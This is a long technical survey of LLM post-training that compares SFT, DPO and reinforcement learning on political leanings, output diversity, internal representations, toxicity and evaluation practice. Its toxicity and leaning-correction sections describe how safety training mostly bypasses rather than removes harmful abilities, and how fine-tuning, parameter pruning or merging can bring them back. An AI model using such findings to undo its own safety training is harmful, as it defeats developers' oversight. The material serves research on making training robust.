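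SFT and DPO probably produce similar scores for different reasons. Suppose 70% of the training answers to a question say yes. A model that fits the SFT data perfectly gives yes a probability of 70%, but the test records only the most probable option, so its answer is always recorded as yes. With DPO, if 70% of the pairs prefer yes, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of yes by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), which is about 4,800 at the β of 0.1 used in this experiment. A model that started at even odds would end up giving yes a probability above 99.9%.

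The researchers' confidence measurements fit this account. After training on a balanced mixture, SFT models scored below 0.25 on a scale from 0 (equal probability for every option) to 1 (certainty), while models trained with SFT followed by DPO scored about 0.7.

Liu and colleagues also computed a score from the full probabilities. By this score, amplification shrank on every path, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear. This score can exaggerate too. If Democrats split 55 to 45 on a question and Republicans 45 to 55, a model that splits 70 to 30 is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are, so it counts as completely Democratic. The results are so far good evidence about which answer a user would see most often, but weaker evidence that SFT learns probabilities more lopsided than its data.

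### Correcting a leaning late in training

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to remove a leaning that a model had already learned. They used SFT to produce 11 Llama checkpoints, ranging from one that never sided with Democrats to one that did so 99% of the time. They then trained each checkpoint further on every mixture.

A second round of SFT on mixtures that were 40% to 60% Democratic brought all 11 checkpoints to equal agreement with the two parties. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they started. DPO brought an extreme checkpoint back to the middle only when a clear majority of pairs favoured the other party.

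This is expected from the DPO loss. When each of two opposing answers is chosen in half the pairs, the loss is lowest at a reward margin of zero, where the policy keeps the odds of its reference model, here the checkpoint that already has the leaning. With β = 0.1, moving an answer from 99% to 50% takes a margin of about 0.46, which minimises the loss only when 61% of the pairs favour the other answer. The SFT loss doesn't use a reference model, so on balanced data it is lowest at 50% wherever the model starts.

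SFT's learning rate was 40 times DPO's, which may have widened the gap between the two methods. Paths with both DPO and GRPO after SFT were even harder to correct. With DPO and then GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama checkpoints, 5 of the Qwen ones and 8 of the OLMo ones did not reach equal agreement on any final mixture. However, the middle stage of these paths had trained on the original, unbalanced mixture, so the final stage had more to undo.

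Both studies suggest going back to the SFT data if a developer finds an unwanted leaning after SFT. A general preference set is unlikely to help, because the two responses in a pair rarely differ in the values they express. Pairs written to correct the leaning can work, but they have to favour the missing view, and a mixture that merely looks fair will tend to preserve the leaning. However, more SFT can overwrite what the model learned in DPO.

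Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering out SFT examples with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly. Liu and colleagues found one way a leaning can get past such a filter. They had Llama models with political, educational or religious leanings answer ordinary questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the leanings, although the data contained no opinion questions. Many SFT sets consist largely of other models' answers, so they could carry leanings in the same way.

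A late correction can also be easy to undo. Liu and colleagues took models that had been through two stages of training and halved the parameter change from the second stage. In models where that stage had reversed a Republican leaning, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped back. In those where it had reversed a Democratic leaning, 48% of the Republican answers did. When both stages had favoured the same party, at most 1% flipped. Prompts that told the reversed models to ignore their instructions and give the other party's answer flipped only 2% to 6% of answers. A corrected model may therefore look stable in conversation but still lose the correction when somebody fine-tunes it or merges it with another model.

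### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Liu and colleagues' scores depend on which option number a model assigns the highest probability, so they are meaningful only after the model has learned the format. Before SFT, the base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, regardless of its content, so the researchers couldn't tell which way the models initially leaned.

A model's choice of option number also can't show how it would handle the subject in conversation, where it might decline to answer, present several views or argue for one. Those differences account for most of what Bhatia and colleagues saw during SFT. Their free-form questions come closer to real use, but their "neutral" label covers both a refusal and a careful account of each side. Neither study can show whether a model that sides with Democrats on a survey would give a Republican user worse advice.

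Comparing a model with a group's most common answer also hides disagreement within the group. On many of the party questions, Democrats and Republicans had similar spreads of opinion, but a different answer was narrowly ahead in each party. Labelling a model Democratic or Republican can therefore exaggerate how much the people surveyed differed by party.

### How the range of answers narrows

A model that expresses fewer opinions may also give less varied answers in general. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured answer diversity at every stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from grade-school mathematics to story writing, and removed any reasoning traces. They used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured diversity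 as the average distance between these vectors. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The −38 for Instruct is easy to misread. Its SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had kept 38% of the base model's diversity. This second round of SFT raised diversity to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. Versions that skipped both phases and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they answered only 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

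Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Two models generated the reasoning examples for Think, while the data for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. DPO then had little left to remove from Think. This explanation is plausible, but the two versions also differed in their starting checkpoints and preference pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

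Differences in training data may help explain why earlier researchers disagreed about which phase reduces variety most. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues that found the steepest loss at DPO, in story writing, and one by Dang and colleagues that attributed a loss of variety in reasoning to SFT. If the data determines where most of the loss occurs, both findings can be correct for the models tested.

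Post-training reduced diversity in meaning more than in wording. For stories, the average distance in meaning between the Think model's answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The post-trained models also had a better style and a richer vocabulary, and an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. To exclude this effect, the researchers repeated the measurement on correct answers only. For prompts with checkable instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57% to 64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

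Variety among correct answers matters when developers use voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, two models were each right about 49% of the time on a single attempt. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15% from voting over 16 samples, while the other gained 7%. When a model's most common answer is a popular misconception, voting lowers accuracy. On TruthfulQA, it did so for every model tested.

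The team tested Think at every stage with its reasoning traces suppressed, and its answers became less accurate but stayed about as similar to one another. The loss of variety therefore seems to be in what the model learned, and changing the output format is unlikely to reverse it.

Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on questions about values, one of the largest losses. The questions came from the same collection that Bhatia and colleagues used. Think's answers still contradicted one another fairly often, but the measurements can't distinguish a model that represents several viewpoints from one that is inconsistent.

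### Representations across SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Researchers can also look at how training changes the vectors inside a model. In Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, the measurement starts with the final-layer vector for the last token of each of many texts. Some directions in this space account for more of the variation between texts than others. If pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, the effective rank is

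effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If four directions account for equal shares of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, it is about 2.6. A higher value means the model spreads its representations over more directions.

Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. It rose steadily during SFT and again during DPO, then fell during RLVR. They point out that the DPO loss has the same form as contrastive losses in computer vision, which train a model to tell matching examples from non-matching ones and are known to raise the effective rank. Separating chosen answers from rejected ones may likewise require the model to use more directions.

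This is consistent with the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, because effective rank is calculated from the model's vectors for many different texts, while Karouzos and colleagues compared several answers to the same prompt. A model can learn to distinguish prompts more finely and still answer any one prompt in nearly the same way each time.

After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model was more likely than the DPO checkpoint to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts. With 256 attempts, the DPO checkpoint did better, which suggests it could still find some rare solutions that the RLVR model no longer reached. But reinforcement learning slightly raised the diversity of Olmo 3 Think's answers, so this pattern may not hold for every model.

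Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and their post-training results come from a single line of models. They also suggest that the expansion during SFT and DPO makes models less robust on unfamiliar data, but their evidence for this is thin. It comes from fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model after different amounts of pretraining, and it includes no test of DPO.

### Whether DPO removes toxic output or bypasses it

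The most detailed work on DPO's internal effects concerns toxic language. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. For each token, a neuron multiplies its own vector by an activation that depends on the context and adds the result to the model's running representation. Some of these vectors make swear words and slurs more likely.

DPO could reduce toxic output by changing those vectors so that the model can no longer produce it. Or it could leave the vectors in place and change the activations so that the model rarely uses the vectors. Researchers call the second case bypassing the ability rather than removing it. A bypassed ability might return after a jailbreak or a little more fine-tuning.

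Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons, through small changes in earlier layers. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) that this explains only a small part of the effect. They trained four models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text and tested them on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic continuations.

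In each original model, the team picked the 256 neurons whose vectors pointed most strongly in a toxic direction. They set these neurons' activations to their average values after DPO and left everything else unchanged. If Lee and colleagues' account were complete, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives results for the same test with a much larger set of neurons.

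| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four large groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons account for 24% of the toxicity reduction from DPO in GPT-2 Medium, the model that Lee and colleagues studied, but only about 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts in activation across the whole network. After DPO, just over half of all neurons contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, so the reduction is the difference between two large opposing effects.

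Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered the activations of neurons whose vectors point towards toxicity and raised those of the others. Changing all four groups reproduced most or all of DPO's effect, partly because the groups include only neurons that had moved in the helpful direction. This selection also explains how the result could be better than DPO's own.

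A second experiment avoids that problem because it uses no information from the DPO models. The team took the 55% of neurons in each group most closely aligned with the toxic direction or its opposite and changed their activations by 1%, each in the direction that should reduce toxicity. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it did with DPO, although a measure of language quality also dropped somewhat. Many small activation changes can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does without changing the model's parameters.

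These results support the view that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place, but the "bypass" is much more diffuse than Lee and colleagues thought. The neurons' vectors barely changed during training, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between before and after, where 1 means the same direction.

The evidence that the ability can easily return is weaker. Yang and colleagues infer that DPO suppresses toxicity only superficially and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring it back, but they didn't test this by disrupting the trained models. They cite other researchers who undid a model's safety training by removing a targeted set of about 3% of its parameters. Liu and colleagues' experiment with halved updates also suggests that suppressed behaviour can return, though it concerned survey answers, not toxic text. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the DPO model on a few toxic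 examples and see whether it relearns the behaviour faster than a model that never had it.

Yang and colleagues applied DPO directly to pretrained models, without SFT, and measured how the models continued a text, so the results don't show how an assistant learns to refuse a request. In the usual sequence, SFT may already have changed many of the same activations before DPO begins.

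## How the model is evaluated after each phase

After each phase, a developer needs to know whether the model learned the training data, whether its answers got better and whether any ability got worse. These questions need different measurements, because a model can fit its data closely and still answer badly, or improve at chat while following instructions less reliably.

| Question | After SFT | After DPO |
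|---|---|---|
| Did it learn the data? | Training and held-out loss | Reward accuracy, reward margin, log-probability of chosen answers |
| Did it get better? | Format checks, benchmarks, reading samples | Benchmarks, judged win rates corrected for length |
| Did anything get worse? | Tests of abilities the data doesn't cover | The same tests, plus answer length and KL divergence |

### Held-out loss after SFT

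Held-out loss is the SFT loss on demonstrations that the developer kept out of training. Computing it takes one pass through the examples and doesn't require generating text, so the developer can do it many times during a run. Comparing it with the training loss shows how much the model is memorising.

| Training examples | Passes | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
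| 2,830 | 40 | 0.033 | 0.770 | 78.7% |
| 28,300 | 15 | 0.123 | 0.403 | 83.9% |
| 283,000 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 88.7% |

The model with the lowest training loss was the least accurate, while held-out loss ranked the three models correctly. But each question pair in this task has one correct label. An open-ended request has many good answers, and a model that gives more probability to a good answer other than the one in the demonstration gets a worse loss. LIMA's perplexity rose while its answers improved. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where benchmark scores kept rising with more passes over the SFT data even as held-out loss went up.

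Held-out loss is good for catching faults, such as a run that learns nothing, but poor for choosing between two checkpoints that both work.

### Format, stopping and what the phase was for

SFT is supposed to teach the model a format and when to stop, and a program can check both. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models from three developers to reason in Greek. Every test prompt specified a final line in a set format, and they counted how often the model omitted that line and how often it reached the token limit without giving a final answer.

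After SFT, about a quarter of the answers lacked the requested final line, which can also affect accuracy scores. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right but omits the final line in 20 of those 80. Its accuracy is 60% under strict scoring and 80% under lenient scoring, which searches the whole answer. Reporting both scores helps distinguish a model that solves fewer problems from one that omits the final line more often.

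A team should also measure the specific behaviour that SFT was meant to change. The Greek models were fine-tuned so that Greek speakers could follow their reasoning, and now they can. The original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 traces, while the released fine-tuned models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Scores on a set of 1,000 questions did not reflect this change, since one of the base models scored 77.2 and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5.

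Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked for forgetting with nine Greek and five English tests that compare the log-probabilities of possible answers. The models generate no text in these tests, so a change in output format can't affect the score. The fine-tuned models scored within a few points of the originals. Such tests detect only the losses they were chosen to measure. For example, the collapse in Apertus 1.5's handling of very long texts didn't show up in its scores on short ones.

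Reading samples can reveal problems that no test covers. Ettinger and colleagues asked each candidate checkpoint for Olmo 3 a set of hand-written questions, which they call "vibe tests". Reading the answers is subjective and hard to repeat, but it's an easy way to notice that a model has become repetitive, evasive or long-winded.

### Reward accuracy and margin after DPO

DPO training programs usually record reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. A pair can count as correct on this measure even when the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability, whereas ranking accuracy compares the two probabilities directly.

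If reward accuracy on held-out pairs stays near 50%, the model has learned nothing from DPO that generalises. A very high figure isn't necessarily good. *Self-Explore* (2024) applied DPO to mathematics and found that reward accuracy quickly approached 100%. The paper suggests that the pairs may have been easy to tell apart because different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers, or that the policy may have overfitted to a limited set of questions.

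Middling accuracy on held-out preference pairs is hard to interpret. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compared DPO with separate reward models trained on the same summarisation pairs in the same order. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on held-out pairs at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. Lower reward accuracy, like lower ranking accuracy, doesn't show that the policy wrote poor summaries.

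The reward margin and the DPO loss are also weak guides. *LIONs* (2024) reports that neither the held-out loss nor the margin tracked scores on chat and knowledge benchmarks across runs with different amounts of preference data. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots DPO loss against win rate for many possible policies in a simple setting, and some policies with a lower loss also have a lower win rate. The loss depends on how well the policy's implicit rewards predict preferences, while the win rate is how often people prefer its answers.

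Plotting the chosen and rejected rewards separately helps because the margin between them can hide a fall in both. With β = 0.1, a chosen reward of −2 means the chosen answer is only about two billionths as likely as it was before DPO, yet the margin is still positive if the rejected reward has fallen further.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) reports results from 16 DPO configurations for a customer-service agent with 9 billion parameters. The agent completed more tasks when the chosen reward stayed positive, but lost much of its earlier ability when that reward turned negative, even though the margins were higher. Tang therefore found the sign of the chosen reward more useful for picking a checkpoint than reward accuracy or the margin.

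The experiment used only 161 preference pairs and one benchmark. The rule also won't suit every DPO run, since some decline in the chosen reward is normal when the model has just been trained on the same chosen answers during SFT. A negative chosen reward is a good reason to read the model's answers before going further, but not enough to reject the checkpoint.

### Distance from the reference model and answer length

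Measuring the policy's KL divergence from the reference model requires new answers sampled from the policy, so the average log-ratio on the preference pairs doesn't measure it. The size of the figure also depends on whether a report gives it per token or per answer. A divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 10 over a typical answer of 500 tokens.

No single KL divergence is right for every model. A value close to zero means that DPO changed the model very little. A large value means that the policy has moved far, but the change could be good or bad. The measure is most useful when two runs have similar win rates, because the model that moved less has probably kept more of what it learned during SFT.

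Length is easier to measure. The developer gives both checkpoints the same prompts and compares the average number of tokens in their answers. A large increase suggests that the policy has learned from the preference pairs to write longer answers, either as well as better ones or instead of them. The unfiltered preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct would have encouraged this, because the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the pairs.

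### What a judge can get wrong

Win rates on tests such as AlpacaEval depend on an LLM judge. Judges have several known biases, and DPO can exploit some of them.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists biases in LLM judges toward the first answer shown, longer answers, answers from the judge's own model family, and confident statements, even false ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also describes position and length bias as well documented across models.

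Position bias is the easiest to correct. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model whose answers always come first gets a win rate of 60%. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results brings the win rate back to 50%.

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct for a judge's preference for longer ones. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then estimates the win rate as if there were no difference. As a simplified example, suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, or log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 gives an adjusted win rate of about 53%. The correction assumes that the statistical model separates the effect of length from that of quality, which is difficult when the longer answers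 really are more complete.

Self-preference is harder to detect, since a judge may favour a related model because it is better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) controls for this with human labels and six unrelated judges. Suppose people prefer a model's answers 50% of the time, a related judge 62% and the unrelated judges 55%. The related judge exceeds the human figure by 12 points and the unrelated judges exceed it by 5, so the self-preference is the difference, 7 points. Measured self-preference was positive for most of the judges and models tested.

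The risk of biased scores is greatest when a developer uses the same judge to label the preference pairs and to test the trained model, as with Zephyr. A second judge from another model family helps, but it may have some of the same biases. Tests that a program can score offer a more independent check.

### What the main tests measure

| Test | Content | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Requests with checkable constraints, such as a word limit | A program checks each constraint |
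| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended requests | An LLM judge compares two answers |
| MATH and AIME | Competition mathematics | A program compares the final answer with the correct one |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | A program runs the code on test cases |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | A program checks the chosen option |
| Safety suites | Harmful requests, often with harmless ones that resemble them | Usually a classifier or an LLM judge |

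A comparison between phases is fair only if both checkpoints are tested under the same conditions. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sampled every answer with the same degree of randomness, allowed up to 32,768 tokens and removed the reasoning trace before scoring. A tighter token limit could lower a phase's score just because that phase made the model reason for longer.

Because sampling is random, the same model gets a slightly different score each time it is evaluated. Averaging over several attempts at every problem reduces this variation. The Olmo team used 32 attempts per AIME problem and 10 per LiveCodeBench problem.

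The team also measured the remaining variation. They ran each test three times on 14 models, calculated the standard deviation of each model's three scores, and averaged these across the models. The result was about 1.2 points for AlpacaEval, 0.9 for IFEval, 0.3 for LiveCodeBench and 0.2 for MMLU.

### Olmo 3 Think before and after DPO

As an example, the table below applies these figures to the published scores for Olmo 3 Think at 32 billion parameters. When two scores each have a standard deviation of s, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.4s. The last column divides each change by √2 × s, assuming every score comes from a single run. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions.

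| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Change | Spread of one score | Change relative to the spread of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | +4.5 | 0.54 | 5.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | +6.1 | 0.29 | 15 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | +9.5 | 1.24 | 5.4 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | +1.9 | 1.48 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | −3.3 | 0.88 | 2.6 |

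The team published no spread for AIME 2025, so the table uses the one for AIME 2024.

The gains in code, competition mathematics and chat are much larger than the variation between runs of a test. The changes on GPQA and MMLU are not, so they are not good evidence that DPO affected what those tests measure. A gain of 1.9 points is weak evidence on GPQA, although it would have been convincing on MMLU.

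The fall on IFEval is less clear, but DPO probably did make Olmo 3 Think somewhat worse at following precise instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version's score also fell, from 77.9 to 75.9 on an average of three runs, as did an earlier development model's, from 79.7 to 75.2. The size of the loss at 32 billion parameters is uncertain. With 17 scores reported for each stage, one change of more than twice the expected spread could easily occur by chance. Another table in the same report lists different IFEval scores for this model, 83.7 after SFT and 82.3 after DPO, and that difference is close to the expected spread.

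The reported spread is an average over 14 models, so any one model's scores may vary more. It also covers only repeated tests of a finished model on the same questions. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 4.5 points means solving the equivalent of 1.35 more of them. Taking 32 samples gives a precise score on those problems, but can't show how the model would do on 30 others.

### Variation between training runs

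Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its score more than retesting it does. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the run that scored 68.7, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any of the differences between recipes that the researchers had been trying to explain.

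They estimated how many training runs of each recipe a fair comparison would need. With a standard deviation σ between runs and a true difference Δ between recipes, the number is roughly

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

If the standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points, a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 11 runs of each recipe. Detecting a 3.2-point difference requires about 40, which few teams can afford. The estimate of the standard deviation is rough because it comes from only three runs, one of them much worse than the others.

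Other models vary less. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with three seeds per method and tested them on grade-school mathematics. The standard deviation was about 0.6 points for both SFT and DPO. For DPO at 3 billion parameters it was 2.0, but that figure comes from only two runs. Training noise depends on the model and the task, so a team can't safely rely on another team's estimate.

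Feng and Yang sampled sonnets from each model with 20 different seeds and reported the average and range of the scores. This shows how stable a finished model's output is, but not how much results vary between training runs, because they trained each configuration only once.

No published figures show how much Olmo 3 Think's scores vary when it is retrained. If they varied as much as in the Greek experiment, even a six-point gain between a single pair of runs could be due to chance. That is unlikely for the main results, because they agree across model sizes. DPO raised the smaller version's scores from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, from 57.6 to 62.7 on AIME 2025 and from 43.9 to 50.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

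### Contamination and unseen tests

A model can score well on a test because its training data included the questions. The Olmo team searched the data from every post-training phase for eight-token sequences that also appear in a test question. They removed a training example if it contained at least half of a question's sequences. A 27-token question has 20 such sequences, so a training example containing ten of them would be removed. The team ignored common phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which would otherwise have produced many false matches.

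This kind of search can miss a paraphrase or translation of a test question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that standard checks had missed contamination that inflated scores on their translated benchmark. Contamination can also distort a comparison between phases. If the test questions appear only in the SFT data, SFT gets credit for an improvement that wouldn't carry over to new questions, and DPO may seem harmful if the model later forgets some of the memorised answers.

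Even with clean data, a team that keeps using the same test to choose its data and settings will gradually fit the recipe to that test, so it also needs tests that it doesn't use for these decisions. To measure how well the model follows precise instructions, Ettinger and colleagues used IFEval during development and treated IFBench, which has different constraints, as unseen.

| Olmo 3 model | IFEval, SFT to DPO | IFBench, SFT to DPO |
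|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 77.9 to 75.9 | 30.0 to 28.3 |
| Think 32B | 83.9 to 80.6 | 37.0 to 34.4 |
| Instruct 7B | 81.7 to 82.0 | 27.4 to 29.3 |
| Instruct 32B | 87.7 to 87.3 | 29.7 to 36.3 |

IFBench scores also fell for both Think models, which strengthens the case that their DPO phase weakened instruction following. For Instruct 32B, IFEval barely moved while IFBench rose by 6.6 points, so a team looking only at IFEval would have missed the improvement. All four models scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval. IFBench's constraints may be harder, but the models may also have mostly learned the familiar kinds of constraint.

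### Choosing a checkpoint

For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the team ran SFT at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 graphics processors for 36 hours. The team then spent about 12 hours evaluating the checkpoints, merging two of them and confirming the choice. The DPO sweep took about 18 hours, with 64 processors for each run.

The team also varied the number of preference pairs, because more training didn't help every ability. In trials for Instruct, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point. The best place to stop therefore depends on which abilities the developer values most. Averaging the scores from all tests also involves such a judgement, because abilities covered by several tests count for more.

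For Instruct, the team removed chat pairs whose two answers differed by more than 100 tokens. This made the model more concise but lowered its scores on mathematics tests, where longer answers help. In informal testing, the team almost always preferred the more concise model to the one with the highest scores.

When a team picks the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy scores, that score tends to overstate how good the checkpoint is. If four checkpoints are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about one point above their true level. The team can correct this by testing the chosen checkpoint again with new samples and reporting only the second score. It still needs to test on unseen questions, because the new samples are responses to the same questions as before.

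Evaluating models that write long reasoning traces takes a lot of compute. Running AIME once with 32 attempts at each of 30 problems produces 960 answers and could use up to 31 million tokens. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that evaluation took 10 to 20% of their computing budget while they developed the recipe on 7-billion-parameter models, before the final sweeps. Using short format tests and a few samples to discard broken checkpoints, then running the full suite on the rest, takes less compute.

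### Why the best SFT score can mislead

The checkpoint that scores best after SFT isn't always the best one to use for DPO, as Wang and colleagues' learning-rate experiments and the work on Olmo 3 showed. In Li and colleagues' work on security flaws, however, the checkpoint that scored best after SFT was also the best one for DPO.

A benchmark usually measures how often the model is right on a single attempt, but the next phase also depends on which other answers it can give. Suppose one model always solves the same 50 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance on each problem. The first scores higher, 50% against 40%. But in 16 attempts at each problem, the second will solve almost every one at least once. It can therefore supply both right and wrong answers for preference pairs on nearly all 100 problems, while the first can't supply such a pair for any of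 them.

Some gains from SFT and DPO also overlap. If one SFT checkpoint outscores another only because it follows the answer format more reliably, and DPO teaches the other to do the same, the advantage disappears.

The most systematic evidence on whether scores after SFT predict the final model's performance comes from reinforcement learning, not DPO. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Eight passes through the same SFT data gave a better score after SFT than two passes did, but a worse model after reinforcement learning.

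The share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts predicted the final result better, and so did held-out loss. A sharp rise in held-out loss indicated that the model had less to gain from reinforcement learning. Held-out loss can therefore help show whether a model has been overtrained for the next phase, even when it is a poor guide to the model's current quality.

These predictors don't always work. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the SFT method with the best scores on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to the worst result after reinforcement learning, and success over many attempts didn't always rank the methods correctly either. The predictors may be even less useful for DPO on a fixed set of pairs, because the pairs can include answers from other models that the policy never produces on its own. Running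 DPO from several checkpoints is a more direct test.

### Comparison runs that credit a gain to its phase

Scores before and after a phase show how much the model changed but not why. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*, that model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 after DPO and its MATH score rose from 74.4 to 86.6, while its safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The DPO phase also added training steps and new answers from stronger models, either of which might have improved the model without any preference loss.

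The most useful control is further SFT on the chosen answers alone. Rafailov and colleagues used it for summarisation, and the Olmo team used it for delta learning. The Olmo scores below are for a 7-billion-parameter development version of Think. The chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average of ten tests |
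|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered the score on all ten tests, while DPO raised seven and lowered three. Access to the chosen answers therefore can't explain DPO's gain. A gentler round of SFT might have done less harm, so the full 8.4-point difference isn't a reliable measure of how much the rejected answers contributed.

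Another control is to reverse the labels in the preference pairs, as Geng and colleagues did for delta learning. This tests whether the direction of the preference matters or whether any further training would have the same effect. Running DPO on the base model shows how much of the final result depends on SFT. A team can also compare DPO with more SFT on the same budget to find out whether the preference phase is worthwhile.

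When another phase follows DPO, a gain from DPO may disappear because the later phase would have produced it anyway. A team can check for this by running the later phase from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on the smaller Think model.

| Starting checkpoint | Before reinforcement learning | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
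| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO's advantage was 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points after it, so most of it remained. Both figures are averages over ten tests from a single training run of each kind. The gap is larger than the usual variation between repeated tests, but the team didn't measure how much it would vary if they retrained the models.

Outside researchers can run some of the missing tests when developers release a checkpoint from every phase, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3 and Xu and colleagues did for Apertus 1.5. They can use new questions and different judges or human raters, and they can start control runs from the same SFT checkpoint.

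## Where reinforcement learning goes relative to the two phases

Developers who combine SFT and DPO with reinforcement learning run the phases in different orders. The Olmo team runs reinforcement learning after DPO, and the Apertus team runs it before. Several leading open recipes have no DPO phase.

### What checked, fresh answers add

A fixed set of preference pairs doesn't change as the model improves, so training may keep correcting mistakes the model no longer makes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the current model answers each prompt several times and an automatic check scores every answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, contrasts the learned judge used in preference tuning with the program, such as a unit test, used in RLVR.

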